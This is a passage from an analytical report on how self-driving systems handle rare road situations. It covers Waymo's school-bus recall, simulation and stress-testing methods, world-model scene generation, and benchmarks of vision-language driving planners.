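So the record is strong evidence that the service injures few people, but much weaker evidence that the car has covered the long tail. Waymo argues that a car unable to handle difficult situations couldn't have such a low crash rate. This argument is convincing for hazards that a large fleet meets all the time, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. It is less convincing for very rare situations, which contribute few crashes however the car behaves, and for situations that the car routes around by stopping or asking for help. A car can also break an important rule without crashing, and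 the crash rate doesn't count those violations.

### Trying to fix one known situation

Waymo's trouble with school buses is a useful test of the data loop because the situation was well known. Stopped school buses are common in the US, and the rule is simple. When a bus flashes red lights and extends its stop sign to pick up or drop off children, drivers must stop and wait.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes what went wrong. Waymo's software had long included features to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus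 or another priority vehicle, and drove the car on to clear the path.

This was a regression, meaning that an improvement to one part of the software broke behaviour elsewhere. A test with a stopped bus might have caught it, but only if the scene also caused the software to classify the car as blocking someone.

The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then passed it. The same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car pulled out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped bus and turned left around it, driving close to children who were getting off. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes this incident, which led the agency to open an investigation in October after a media report.

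Waymo knows of 12 citations for the fault between 25 September and 14 November. Its cars were then driving about 2 million miles a week, according to an NHTSA statement in TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. That is about one citation for every 1.2 million miles. The true rate of violations was probably higher, because only recorded violations can lead to citations. Still, a fault that appears this rarely can easily go undetected in a staged release.

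Waymo responded quickly once its engineers noticed that its cars were passing school buses more often. They found the cause in October, and on 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal release schedule. The hotfix made waiting for a school bus take priority over getting out of another vehicle's way. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known case. On 10 December, when every car already had the fix, the company filed a software recall covering 3,067 vehicles. In a software recall, a company formally reports a safety defect to NHTSA and corrects it by changing the software.

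The violations continued after Waymo told the Austin school district on 5 November that updates were in place. On 20 November the district's lawyer replied that five of its 19 recorded violations had happened since then. In one, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Some of the five may have involved cars still waiting for the update, since the rollout wasn't complete until 17 November, but that can't explain the later ones. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026.

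The district had also tried to help Waymo collect data. In early December its transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, offered buses and a car park for testing. Waymo brought two cars, the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers, and the session lasted four hours. Hafezizadeh said two or three more violations followed the session.

That isn't surprising in hindsight. The August fault arose after a car had already slowed or stopped for a bus, because the software was wrong about who was waiting for whom. Seven buses would show the software a variety of lights and stop arms, which would help if the cars were failing to recognise them. But a car park has no side streets or queue of impatient drivers, and four hours is little time to recreate them.

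The later violations may also have had other causes. On 12 January, for instance, a car passed a bus after a remote employee wrongly told it that the bus's signals were off, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator. By Li and colleagues' rule, this counts as a new kind of failure, because the November hotfix couldn't have prevented it, though a parent would see the same failure as before. A single entry on a list of known problems, such as "passing a stopped school bus", may therefore include a few rare cases that need separate fixes.

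Human drivers pass school buses too. Cameras on Austin's 519 buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, down from 10,000 to 12,000 before the district installed its current cameras in 2024. Waymo's 24 are a tiny share of that, but we can't say whether its cars did better or worse than people without knowing how often they met a stopped bus. NHTSA asked Waymo for that number. Hafezizadeh attributes the drop in illegal passes partly to fewer repeat offenders, so individual drivers seem to learn from a fine. All of Waymo's cars run the same software, so the company could in principle use a single violation to correct the whole fleet, which makes repeated violations harder to excuse.

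As of November 2026, the matter is still open. NHTSA has begun a recall query, a formal check on whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. The agency found that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the remedy (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

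Eight months without a citation suggest that later updates may have worked where the first did not, but schools were closed for part of that time, and violations can go uncited. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in March that no Waymo car had struck a child in the Austin incidents. Waymo's cars may now handle stopped school buses, but this took at least two attempts, a great deal of data and close attention from regulators. Waymo handled closed freeway lanes differently. In November 2026, it recalled 4,488 cars without a final fix and kept them off freeways (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*).

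### Tesla's bet on its customers' miles

Tesla is relying more heavily on real-world data. Its customers' cars record data while their owners supervise the driver-assistance software, so the company can gather miles far faster than a robotaxi operator that has to buy every car. In 2016 its chief executive, Elon Musk, expected worldwide regulatory approval to take about 6 billion miles of driving.

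A target like this could be the distance needed to learn enough rare situations or the distance needed to prove that the car is safe. The first depends on how heavy the tail is and how well the data loop picks out useful moments. One of Kalra and Paddock's estimates for the second also ran to billions of miles. Supervised miles can help with learning, especially when an owner takes over, because the takeover marks a mistake the software was about to make. They are poor evidence of how the car would drive alone, because the owner prevents some of the crashes it would have had.

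Tesla has driven far fewer miles than Waymo without a supervisor. On an earnings call in July 2026, its head of AI said that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). In autumn 2025, Waymo's fleet was driving that far in less than a day and a half. It is unclear what Tesla counts as "notable", whereas Waymo's comparison uses fixed definitions of injury and airbag crashes.

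Even if "notable" includes every crash with an injury, the claim is weak evidence. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, average human drivers would have about 1.2 such crashes in 380,000 miles, and would have none about 29% of the time. By the rule of three, Tesla would need roughly 920,000 unsupervised miles without an injury crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower.

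## Practising rare situations in simulation

A fleet's recordings contain only what its cars have encountered, so developers also rely heavily on simulation. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) puts the company's simulated driving at tens of billions of miles. The usefulness of a simulated mile depends on where its scenes come from and how closely they resemble real ones.

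### Replaying and altering real drives

In the simplest kind of simulation, engineers feed sensor data from a recorded drive to new software and look for moments when it would act differently from the old version. This is an easy way to catch a regression such as Waymo's school-bus fault, if somebody saved a suitable recording. But the replay stops being realistic as soon as the new software does something different, because the other road users still follow their recorded paths. If the car brakes earlier than it did in the recording, the van behind may drive straight through it. Engineers call this open-loop simulation, as opposed to closed-loop simulation, where the car's actions change what happens next.

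Developers can let the car leave its recorded path by reconstructing the scene in three dimensions and rendering what the cameras would have seen from elsewhere. This works for small departures, but according to *X-World* (2026), which presents a driving simulator, it fails when the car makes a significant lane change or takes a completely different route. For example, the reconstruction can't show the far side of a parked lorry if the cameras never recorded it.

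Developers can also make a log of ordinary traffic more dangerous by changing one vehicle's path so that it threatens the car under test. One log can yield many near misses, but *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) points out that the results depend heavily on the original layout. If the chosen vehicle started too far away, it either never becomes a threat or has to drive with unrealistic aggression to reach the car. *RCG* (2025) describes a way to keep the aggression realistic by modelling it on real crashes. Training against vehicles that behave this way raised success rates by 9.2% on average, though the researchers measured this in simulation too.

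### Searching for the likeliest crash

Engineers who alter logs by hand have to guess which changes will cause trouble. In adaptive stress testing, a search algorithm does the guessing. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applies the method to a car with noisy sensors approaching a pedestrian crossing. The algorithm controls the car's surroundings and looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a collision. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) writes the problem as follows:

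maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ), subject to sₜ being in E

Each s is the state of the scene at one moment, each a is a disturbance the algorithm chooses, and E is the set of failures. The simulator must be able to reset, advance one step at a time, and report how probable each step was and whether it ended in a failure.

The search looks for the most likely crashes because it would otherwise be too easy to find one. Almost any car will hit a pedestrian who sprints out from behind a wall. A crash in which a brief sensor error hides a pedestrian who is walking normally is more likely, and engineers can learn more about the car from it.

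Even so, Corso, Du and colleagues found in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) that the search tended to end in crashes no car could avoid and to repeat the same kinds of failure. When they added knowledge about driving to the search, it found a wider range of failures. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) addresses the repetition by training a generative model on the whole distribution of failures. But its test case was a junction with only one other vehicle, and *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) notes that searches for failures often scale poorly to scenes with many road users.

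Simulated tests still produce crashes that even a careful driver could not have avoided. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, checked each simulated crash against a UN regulation's model of a careful and competent human driver. If the model driver would have avoided the crash, they attributed it to the car's software. They designed a search method to find such crashes, and 88.7% of the crashes it found met this test. This was about twice the share for the best competing method, so more than half of that method's crashes were poor evidence of a defect. The new method's share fell to 57.5% on German roundabouts.

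A developer also can't work out from a list of simulated crashes how often the car will crash, because five hundred different failures might together happen once a week or once a century.

### Importance sampling

To estimate a crash rate, developers could simulate ordinary traffic and count the crashes, but this would take almost as many simulated miles as real ones. Importance sampling takes far fewer. The simulator draws dangerous events more often than they really occur, and the developers then correct for this by giving each crash a smaller weight. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, give the formula:

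estimated crash rate = (1/n) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over the tests that end in a crash

Here n is the total number of tests, p(x) is the probability of scenario x in real traffic, and q(x) is its probability in the simulator.

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously on a self-driving car in one of every 10,000 encounters. The car crashes in 2% of these cases and never crashes otherwise, so its true crash rate is 2 per million encounters. A simulation of ordinary traffic would need about 50 million encounters to produce 100 crashes. Now suppose the simulated driver cuts in dangerously half the time. Then 10,000 encounters will include about 5,000 dangerous cut-ins and 100 crashes. Each crash has a weight of p/q = 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated rate is 100 × 0.0002/10,000, or 2 per million, which matches the true rate using 5,000 times fewer encounters than the ordinary simulation.

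If p is wrong, the estimate will be wrong however many tests the developer runs. If dangerous cut-ins really happen once in 1,000 encounters, for example, the estimated crash rate is ten times too low. The estimate is also too low if the simulator never draws some of the scenarios in which the car would crash. Developers often use a simplified stand-in for the car to choose q. Yang and colleagues warn that the simulator will then rarely test weaknesses that the car has but the stand-in lacks. They reduce this risk by using several stand-ins and adjusting the mixture as results come in.

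Long scenarios cause a further problem, because a few drives can have weights so large that they outweigh all the others. A drive through busy traffic involves a huge number of small decisions by other road users, and its weight is the product of p/q for every decision that the simulator altered. If it altered 100 decisions, and each multiplied the weight by 0.9 or 1.1, the weight could be anywhere from about 0.00003 to 14,000.

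### Dense reinforcement learning

Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues published a way around this problem in *Nature* in 2023. Their simulator alters other drivers' natural behaviour only at critical moments, which keeps the number of altered decisions small.

In the simulation, a neural network decides when another driver should do something dangerous. It learns by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error, with a reward for crashes. Nearly all simulated driving is uneventful, so ordinary reinforcement learning would take far too long. The team instead used dense reinforcement learning, which deletes the uncritical moments from the training record and joins up the critical ones. If a crash was possible in only five seconds of a ten-minute drive, the network learns from those five seconds.

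The team then drove real cars among virtual traffic on two test tracks in Michigan. The University of Michigan's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) reports a saving of 99.99% of test miles, a factor of 10,000, although its headline gives a factor of 1,000. Liu's group later gave a range of 1,000 to 100,000 in *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025).

In *TeraSim*, Sun and colleagues tested Autoware, an open-source driving program, in about 6,000 simulated runs over 936 hours. They estimated that it would crash about once every 240 miles, compared with about once every 540,000 miles for an average human driver. They gave Autoware's planner perfect information about its surroundings, so the estimate leaves out any crashes that its sensors might cause.

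This estimate again depends on p. Sun and colleagues give each hazard a probability that should match its real-world frequency, and they calibrate the total against crash statistics. This calibration is feasible for rear-end collisions, which police have counted for decades, but nobody records how often pedestrians lean on stop signs.

### The curse of rarity

*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) argues that the same difficulty affects deep learning in general. Training adjusts a model's parameters by the average of the changes computed from each example. If dangerous events are rare, most examples contain no information about them, and the random variation they add to the average hides the effect of the few useful examples.

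Liu and Feng prove a version of this for the case where the ordinary examples' pushes average out to zero. Discarding those examples then leaves the overall average unchanged and, under a further assumption, divides the variance by at least 1/p, where p is the probability that an example is critical. If one example in a million is critical, the variance falls at least a millionfold. They add that ordinary examples in driving data often outnumber critical ones by more than a million to one, whereas existing remedies for unbalanced data usually handle ratios of less than a thousand to one. The problem also gets worse as cars improve, since a safer car has fewer dangerous moments to learn from.

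The assumption about ordinary examples is reasonable for a network learning to drive dangerously, because it has little to learn from people behaving well. It is much less reasonable for the car's own software, which learns most of its skills from ordinary driving. The theorem therefore supports using dense reinforcement learning to test cars more than to train them.

Liu and Feng also claim that the main difficulty with dangerous events is their rarity, so whether they have a long tail isn't essential. This is true for a single known danger, but not for a whole programme of testing and fixing. Koopman imagines two cars that meet dangerous surprises equally often, but a billion test miles help only the car that meets few kinds of surprise.

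### Generating scenes with a world model

A world model can show things that no fleet has encountered, whereas the methods described so far rearrange what engineers have recorded or programmed. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes one such simulator, which NVIDIA built by further training a general video model on about 21,000 hours of driving from 15 countries. Engineers start a simulation with an image, a text description of the weather and light, and a map in which boxes represent other road users. The model generates the next few frames of video, the driving software responds to them, the simulator moves the car, and the cycle repeats. The scene could include a snowstorm, or a mattress on the roof of a car. However, the other road users' paths can come from a recording, in which case the traffic may not react when the car brakes, even though the view changes correctly.

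Waymo announced its own version, the Waymo World Model, in February 2026. Waymo built it on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model, which learned from a large and varied collection of videos. Further training enabled it to generate lidar data (laser measurements of distance) as well as camera images. Engineers can change the car's own driving in a simulation, for example to see what would have happened if it hadn't yielded. They can also rearrange the road, the traffic lights and the other road users, or ask in words for changes such as fog or a different time of day. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded.

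Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it, and an elephant. They show what the model can generate, but The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* noted that Waymo shared no benchmark results or independent evaluations with the announcement. Nor did Waymo say in the announcement how much the model has improved its driving. A convincing test would use recordings of real rare events to compare software that had practised in generated scenes with software that hadn't. Generating a flood doesn't guarantee that the cars can handle one. DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled about 3,800 cars in May 2026 because some couldn't avoid standing water.

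Other developers have published only a little more. *X-World 1.6* (2026) says that internal road testers noticed qualitative improvements in software trained in its world model. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* gives preliminary figures for a driving model built from the world model itself. The driving model had a collision rate of 4.2%, compared with 6.9% for one about five times larger, but this test was also in simulation.

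Generated scenes can also drift away from reality. The world model builds each new frame on frames it generated earlier, while the driving software reacts to those frames and takes the car to places the recording doesn't cover. *HelloWorld* (2026) identifies this as a central challenge, because the world model and the driving software both increasingly operate outside the recorded data. The long examples in *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) last up to 45 seconds, long enough for most near misses but not for a lengthy negotiation with a road worker.

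### Measuring the gap

In *Drive&Gen*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how differently a driving model behaves on real and generated video. Most of the team worked at Waymo, but they used an earlier video model than the Waymo World Model. They generated a copy of each of 5,000 real clips, with the same road layout, vehicles, weather and time of day. The driving model's average error over five seconds was about 14% higher on the copies.

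In a stricter test, the driving model planned ten paths for each real clip and ten for its copy. A copy passed if the two sets differed by no more than chance could explain. About 70% of the copies passed. Perfect copies would have passed about 95% of the time, so the generated video changed the model's behaviour in at least a quarter of the scenes.

The true share could be much higher. When the researchers stopped specifying the other vehicles' positions, the video model put many of them in the wrong places, yet 55% of the copies still passed. A pass is therefore weak evidence that the driving model responded to the same scene.

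The clips were only 128 pixels square, and newer world models produce much sharper video, so the gap may have narrowed since. But sharpness alone isn't enough. *ZYT-World* (2026) lists the number of cameras, their calibration and their pixel statistics among the things a simulator should match, because any mismatch can cause the driving software to misread the scene. Developers can measure the gap only where they have real recordings to compare. They have plenty of ordinary streets but hardly any of tornadoes, where they rely on simulation most.

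The behaviour of simulated road users is another source of error. In one of the Autoware crashes, a driver cut in, Autoware braked to a halt and then pulled away very slowly, and the vehicle behind ran into it. Whether this is a serious weakness depends on how attentive real drivers are in that position. A simulation with overly careless drivers makes the car look more dangerous than it is, while one with overly forgiving drivers misses crashes that will happen on the road.

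### Who thinks of the scenario?

An engineer can type "elephant" because everyone knows that elephants exist, but would find it harder to think of asking for two stop signs that differ only in whether the pole goes into the ground. A search algorithm can find combinations that nobody thought of, but only among the disturbances its programmers allow.

Self-play relies less on people to imagine rare situations. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same driving model control all the road users in a simulation, so new conflicts arose as the copies learned. To make this fast enough, they used a crude world with plain boxes for vehicles and pedestrians. They then adapted the model's vision to real camera images.

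On a photorealistic driving benchmark, their model scored 38.5, compared with 35.7 for a model of the same design that learned from human driving. But in the benchmark's most extreme scenes, it scored 21.6, compared with 32.5 for the other model. Self-play can produce an endless supply of traffic conflicts, but a simulated world made of boxes contains no hand-held signs or thin dog leashes.

### Robots that walk and robots that grasp

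Walking is the clearest success for training robots in simulation. In 2020, a team led by ETH Zurich trained a four-legged robot's walking controller entirely in simulation, on rigid virtual ground. The real robot then walked through mud, snow, rubble and running water, none of which were in the simulation. By this report's definition, it had covered those kinds of terrain.

Walking suits simulation because it depends mostly on the robot's own body, which engineers can measure, and because the feet touch the ground only briefly and in a few places. Developers also randomly vary the friction, the robot's weight and its motor strength during training, so that the real values probably fall within the range the robot has practised. If a foot still slips, the robot can detect this from its joints and correct its next step.

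Handling objects is harder to simulate because success depends on the details of contact. Whether a plate slips from a robot's fingers depends on a small patch of surface, its friction and the force of the grip. A slight error in simulating any of these can produce a successful grasp where a real robot would drop the plate. The robot must also handle thousands of different objects, many of which bend or squash. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026), from a company that builds such simulations, adds that objects shift, clutter accumulates and physical interactions vary from one attempt to the next.

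Simulators that learn from recordings of real objects don't need anyone to write down the physics of cloth or rope, but they are only as good as those recordings. *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation*, by Wang, Chou and colleagues, includes a demonstration in which users move two simulated robot arms that handle cloth. The researchers warn that the cloth will look strange if a user pushes the arms somewhere outside the training data.

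## Using general knowledge where examples are missing

Real recordings and simulation give a machine more examples of rare situations, but a machine with enough general knowledge might handle those situations without the extra examples. The text and pictures used to train a large language model cover road workers, their clothing, what their signs mean and why traffic has to wait for them. A model that could apply this knowledge to driving might wait correctly the first time it encountered a road worker's sign.

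If so, the missing mass is a poor guide to how often a machine will fail, because a situation counts as new even if people have written about it at length. Koopman mentions two Pittsburgh customs, the chairs that residents put out to reserve parking spaces and the "Pittsburgh left", in which a driver turning left goes ahead of oncoming traffic as the light turns green. A fleet from elsewhere would have no recordings of either, but a language model's training text probably describes both. Koopman's team also found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data left out rain and roadworks. A model trained on a huge variety of pictures is unlikely to have that gap.

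The case for using general knowledge is strongest for unusual combinations of ordinary features, because no fleet will record them all. A model with knowledge of why a loose pole differs from a fixed one doesn't need a recording of each. Feldman's argument for memorising rare examples is also weaker when a model can infer the answer from other knowledge. But this helps a car only if the model detects the relevant detail, reaches the right conclusion in time, and drives accordingly.

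### Turning a language model into a driver

Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text. They then train it to produce a path for the car as well. Waymo built EMMA, a 2024 research model, this way from Google's Gemini. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes EMMA as handling planning, object detection and road understanding in a single language space, so a path can be a list of coordinates written as text. EMMA took in only a few images at a time, used no lidar, and needed so much computation that it was hard to run in a car.

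Waymo says the foundation model behind its current cars has two parts. A fast network combines data from all the sensors, while a slower vision-language model, trained from Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. Waymo also uses large versions of its models to train smaller ones that run in the car.

In NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a language model receives camera images and the car's recent motion, and writes a short explanation of what the car should do, such as moving to the right to avoid construction barriers. A separate decoder then uses the images and the explanation to generate a path for about the next six seconds, so the explanation can change what the car does.

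The model still needed a lot of driving data. NVIDIA's dataset contained 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on 700,000 clips with explanations that link something visible to a specific decision. They avoided vague explanations, such as "the car should be cautious", because these don't determine an action. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward good explanations, actions that matched them, and safe paths.

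The newest versions divide the work between large and small models. In August 2026, NVIDIA released the weights of Alpamayo 2 Super, which has 34 billion parameters according to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*. NVIDIA intends it for data centres, where it can label recordings and produce outputs for smaller models to learn from (distillation). Alpamayo 2 Edge followed in November for use in the car. It has 2 billion parameters and writes explanations only when needed, according to NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026).

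Distillation transfers only part of the large model's knowledge, because the small model is trained on the large model's answers about scenes that the developers chose. If none of those scenes includes a worker's sign, the small model gets no answers about one, and the large model won't be running in the car when a sign appears. The small model may pick up some general habits of reasoning, but distillation is to a large extent another way of producing examples.

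### How Waymo tests planners on rare scenes

Waymo released the WOD-E2E dataset to test planners on rare situations. It contains 4,021 clips of 20 seconds each, in 11 clusters: roadworks, intersections, pedestrians, cyclists, manoeuvres on multi-lane roads, manoeuvres on single-lane roads, vehicles cutting in, debris and animals, special vehicles such as ambulances, a hand-picked "Spotlight" cluster, and everything else.

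To find the clips, Xu and colleagues wrote rules for each cluster and applied them to driving logs in which software had already labelled the objects and their movements. One rule for roadworks looks for people in uniform directing traffic. For the Spotlight cluster, the team used Gemini to search for particular unusual objects. The rules selected 6,888 miles from logs covering 6.39 million miles. Human reviewers kept about 30% of the selected miles, or roughly 0.03% of all the driving.

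That figure covers all the clusters together and equals about one mile in 3,000. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week would encounter around 600 miles of such driving in that time. Many of these situations are therefore uncommon but not new to Waymo, and the rules could find only what somebody had thought to look for. The 2,037 training clips also come from the same search as the test clips, so a good score shows that a planner can handle rare driving after seeing related examples, which is easier than handling a situation with no examples.

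Human raters decide what counts as a good plan. They pick the moment when the critical event becomes visible and choose three possible paths for the next five seconds, at least one of which must be acceptable. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. Under this basic rule, a path loses the same 2 points for a collision as for a late reaction, although raters can deduct extra points when a path has several faults.

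A planner then gets a score for how closely its own path matches a rated one:

score = s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

Here s is the rated path's score and d is the distance between the two paths, divided by the distance allowed. At higher speeds, the distance allowed is 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways after three seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five. At each of these times, the planner gets the highest of its scores against the three rated paths. The two scores are averaged, and anything below 4 becomes 4. For example, a plan might match a path rated 10 after three seconds but be 2.7 metres to one side of it after five. Its scores would be 10 and 3.2, which average 6.6.

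The score doesn't show how bad a failure is, because it never goes below 4. A planner that turns right when every rated path turns left gets 4, whether or not it would have hit someone. If a planner always either matched a path rated 9 or got the minimum, an average of 8.1 would mean it failed 18% of the time.

The rater score is still more informative than the usual measure, average distance from the recorded path. In an experiment reported in the supplement to *WOD-E2E*, a simulated car followed the rated paths while other road users reacted. The rater score agreed with the simulator's safety and progress measures on the best path 82% of the time, compared with 51% for average distance.

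### The best scores, with and without language

*How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) has the highest published score on the hidden test set, 8.135. Seo and Joa used Alpamayo 1.5 and adjusted how strongly its written reasoning affected its plans. In *DriveMA* (2026), a language model writes only a brief command before it plans a path. *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses no language model. Its planner proposes 64 paths, looks more closely at the parts of the image that each path would cross, and ranks the paths. It still has some general visual knowledge because it builds on an image model trained for other purposes.

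| Planner | Language before the plan | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5, adjusted by Seo and Joa | An explanation | 8.135 |
| GGDriver, from Sun and colleagues | None | 8.110 |
| *DriveMA*, larger version | A brief command | 8.079 |

The planner without language is only 0.025 points behind the leader. Training seems to matter more. Three earlier planners built on the same family of language models, Qwen2.5, scored between 7.556 and 7.986. Xu and colleagues attribute the spread to differences in training data, explanation style and reinforcement learning.

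Some of the progress may also come from training directly on the score. *DriveMA* used the score as a reward when training on the 479 clips for which Waymo has published human ratings. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that this kind of training can overfit to the details of a metric, and that human ratings depend on the raters' instructions and how the scenario is framed.

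General knowledge should help most in the Spotlight cluster, which contains unusual objects. The smaller version of DriveMA scored 7.251 there, compared with 8.060 overall. Four planners that don't write commands or explanations scored between 6.414 and 7.094 on Spotlight. The apparent advantage for language was no larger in these stranger scenes. The smaller DriveMA led the best of the four by 0.16 points on Spotlight and by 0.20 overall.

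Small models without language also do well in simulation. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a model with 68 million parameters that outperforms Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, which each have about 150 times as many, in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's own simulator. The small model's training data included about seven hours from AlpaSim's training scenes, which may have helped. A better average score in a simulator is also weak evidence of how any of these models would respond to a worker's sign it had never seen.

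### What the written reasoning adds

These planners differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of reasoning. *Alpamayo-R1* reports a cleaner comparison, in which researchers fine-tuned copies of one model on the same clips, with or without written explanations. Each copy proposed six paths, and the researchers measured how far the closest one was from the path driven. Explanations reduced this distance by 5% on the general test set, from 0.834 to 0.794 metres, and by 13% on a set of challenging scenes, from 0.994 to 0.868 metres. Using brief commands instead of explanations achieved about half of the improvement on the challenging scenes.

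The gain was larger in harder scenes, as we would expect if reasoning helps with rare situations. But the explanations were also extra training labels for driving scenes, so the gain may not come from knowledge the model already had. In 75 difficult simulated scenes, the model with explanations left the road in 11% of them, versus 17% without explanations. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, which is well within the margin of error.

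Seo and Joa tested whether the explanation matters while the car is driving. Alpamayo 1.5 generates a path in ten steps. At each step they ran its decoder with and without the explanation, and combined the results:

adjusted step = step without + w × (step with − step without)

With w = 0 the explanation has no effect, with w = 1 the model works normally, and a higher w exaggerates the effect. They also trained a controller to choose w at each step. In 300 simulated scenes, the results were as follows:

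| Influence of the explanation | Scenes passed | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None (w = 0) | 243 | 21 |
| Half (w = 0.5) | 254 | 10 |
| Full (w = 1) | 252 | 13 |
| Chosen at each step | 262 | 7 |

The explanations seem to help, but the model did best when their influence was sometimes reduced. Each setting had only one run per scene, so chance may account for some of the differences. The decoder had learned to expect an explanation, so a model trained without explanations might have passed more than 243 scenes. When Seo and Joa instead compared single plans with recorded drives, removing the explanation reduced the error by 3%, and halving its influence reduced it by 10%.

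### How long a car can spend reasoning

On a powerful workstation chip, Alpamayo-R1 takes 29 milliseconds to plan a path without an explanation and 99 milliseconds with one. The extra 70 milliseconds are used to write 40 tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time. A car at 30 miles per hour travels about a metre in those 70 milliseconds. For Alpamayo 2 Edge on a computer designed for cars, NVIDIA gives a total of 160 to 190 milliseconds, in which the same car would travel up to 2.5 metres.

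These delays are short compared with a human driver's reaction time, but they allow only a sentence or two of reasoning. Generating 4,000 tokens at the same speed would take 7 seconds, and the car would travel more than 90 metres in that time. Longer reasoning is practical only if the car can slow down or stop first, as Koopman did when he saw the dog in the road.

### Reasons that don't match the driving

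A written explanation can misdescribe the scene, and even an accurate one can fail to produce the right action. Seo and Joa cite a finding that fewer than half of a driving model's explanations matched the scene. In one of their own examples, the explanation called for a lane change that the road didn't allow, and the unadjusted model followed it. In another, the explanation was correct but the planned path went much too far ahead.

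*Alpamayo-R1* reports a consistency score, out of 1, for how often the planned movement matched the explanation. Before reinforcement learning, the score was 0.62. When the researchers rewarded only explanation quality, another model's grade for the explanations rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but consistency fell to 0.53 and the planned paths became slightly less accurate. Adding a reward for consistency raised consistency to 0.85, and path accuracy also improved.

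This is a real improvement, but about one plan in seven still fails the check. Some of those failures may be harmless, since the check also fails any explanation it can't convert into a recognised driving decision. A mismatch between explanation and plan can even be fortunate when the explanation is wrong. Still, at this failure rate, a sensible explanation is poor evidence that the car will act sensibly.

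Koopman argues more broadly that machines lack common sense and are "uneven at best" at imitating it. For safety, this unevenness matters more than whether a model has common sense. A car may be able to handle a burning lorry but not a worker's sign, so its developers can't infer from success in one situation that it will succeed in another. They would have to test it on many kinds of situation, and would again face the problem of counting them.

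Waymo's experience gives some support to Koopman. Although the company has access to Gemini, one of its cars tried to pass a police traffic break, in which an officer deliberately holds back the traffic behind. Most drivers would have understood what was happening. We can't tell from one incident how often general knowledge helps a Waymo car, because nobody reports the strange situations it handles well. But the incident does show that having a vision-language model somewhere in the system isn't enough to cover a situation people find easy.

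### Models in the car and models in the data centre

The planning results for Alpamayo, DriveMA and GGDriver come from models with 10 billion parameters or fewer. They show modest gains from reasoning and no clear advantage for language. They are good evidence about models that could fit in a car in 2026, but much weaker evidence about the frontier models of late 2026, which are far more capable and can reason for much longer.

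NVIDIA compared Alpamayo 2 Super with larger general-purpose models on LingoQA, a set of questions about driving scenes. Alpamayo 2 Super scored 15.1 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro and 23.2 points higher than GPT-4o. But those models date from 2025 and 2024, so the result doesn't show that a specialised model still beats the best general ones. Answering questions about a scene is also different from driving through it, although general-purpose language models can now control robots to some extent.

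A frontier model would be too slow to steer a moving car, but it could advise one that has stopped. When a car stops in front of an empty bag, for instance, a large model in a data centre could examine the camera images and give the answer that a remote employee gives today. The smaller model in the car would still have to detect when advice is needed.

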